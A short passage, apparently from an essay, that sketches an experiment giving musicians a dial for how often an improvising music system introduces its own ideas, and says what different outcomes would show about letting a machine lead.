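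A better test would give musicians a dial for how often the system introduces its own ideas, and record where they set it over several weeks. Half would play with a version that builds its ideas on what they have just played, and half with one that doesn't. If both groups kept the dial low, they probably wouldn't want a machine to lead. If only the second group did, the obstacle to letting a machine lead would be technical. If players turned the dial up on a system that developers could have built twenty years ago, researchers have been too cautious. The result would apply only to musicians willing to take part, which would probably exclude anyone who objects in principle to a machine introducing its own ideas.
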